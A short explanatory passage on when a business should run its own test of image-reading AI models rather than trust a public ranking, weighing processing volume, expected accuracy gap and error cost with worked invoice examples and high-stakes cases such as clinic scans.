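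A private test is worth running only if choosing a better model would save more than the test costs. The yearly saving is roughly the number of images processed per year, times the expected simple regret of choosing from the public ranking (the expected gap in accuracy between the best model and the chosen one), times the cost of an error.

Suppose the public favourite is 3 points less accurate than the best model on the shortlist, and each error costs $5. A firm with 200 invoices a month would save $360 a year by finding the better model. Labelling 300 invoices would cost $600 at the $2 per document that Patel and colleagues assume, not counting engineering time. A firm with 10,000 invoices a month would save $18,000 a year, so it should run the test.

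The regret could also be much larger than 3 points, as it was on a few tasks in the study by Kwon and colleagues. Even a small firm should therefore test models on 20 or 30 of its own images before relying on a public ranking. This test will usually reveal a disastrous model, though it won't distinguish between good ones.

A public ranking is also enough if the task is so easy that all the candidates do it well. In the cheque study, every commercial system identified the bank with an F1 of at least 0.98, so a firm that needed only the bank's name could choose on price. IMDA accepts a public benchmark in place of custom tests when the benchmark is well designed and represents the buyer's situation.

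Testing is worthwhile even at low volume if a single error could do serious harm. A clinic that reads 50 scans a month has more reason to test than a shop that captions 50,000 product photographs and has someone check the captions before publication.
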